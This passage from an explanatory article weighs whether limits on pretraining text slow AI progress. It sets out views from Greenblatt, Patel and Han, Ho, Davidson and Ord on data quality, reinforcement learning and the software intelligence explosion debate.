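Greenblatt had questioned what such a result would mean while the experiment was still under way. He says the step from OpenWebText to FineWeb, another filtered web dataset, is "better described as an algorithmic improvement", because researchers achieved it by running experiments and processing web pages better, and experts had to write little. This weakens the first step of the argument for a slowdown. If most of the gain came from knowing how to choose text, progress didn't depend on multiplying the supply of human work, and automated researchers could run similar experiments.

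Patel and Han accept that automated research might speed up this work. They also point out that most of their datasets are selections from the same web archive, and that there is a limit to how much developers can improve a fixed collection. Greenblatt is right about how developers made past gains, but similar gains may not remain.

The distinction also matters for Davidson's forecast. Ho thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely if much of the past progress came from scaling up a few inventions, because compute would no longer grow quickly. If the progress came from better data, AI might be able to continue it at constant compute by building better environments.

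Greenblatt proposed a more decisive comparison. One team would train a model with today's methods and very few human experts, and another would use 2024 methods with a huge number of experts. He expects the first model to do quite well. Nobody has published such a test. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise.

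### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Among the open models surveyed earlier, the largest published token count didn't rise between April 2025 and April 2026. If progress had depended on adding pretraining text, it should have slowed noticeably.

Davidson believes that a lack of good web text held AI back in 2025 compared with a world that had more of it, but that reinforcement learning and other new techniques kept up the overall pace. Ho observes that capabilities improved over the year before his analysis without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Patel and Han also attribute much of the last two years' progress to reinforcement learning. None of them measures how much faster progress would have been with more text, and closed developers may have used more text than the public record shows.

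Developers who were short of text could have compensated with much larger models, but prices weakly suggest that they mostly didn't. Larger models cost more to run, and Greenblatt recalls only a small price increase, from about $30 per million tokens of output for GPT-4 to about $50 for Mythos. Greenblatt thinks developers ​kept models smaller because smaller models let them experiment faster and suit reinforcement learning better, and because some very large training runs, such as GPT-4.5, went badly. Prices are only a rough guide to size, since they also depend on chips and profit margins.

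The record so far is evidence against the simple prediction that progress would stall when pretraining text stopped growing. It is weaker evidence against Patel's view, because he counts reinforcement learning as another way of producing data. The record also comes from a period when expanding reinforcement learning took unusually little compute. Ord pointed out that expanding it takes much more compute once it already uses as much as pretraining. A slowdown after that point would be hard to interpret, because developers could be short of both data and compute.
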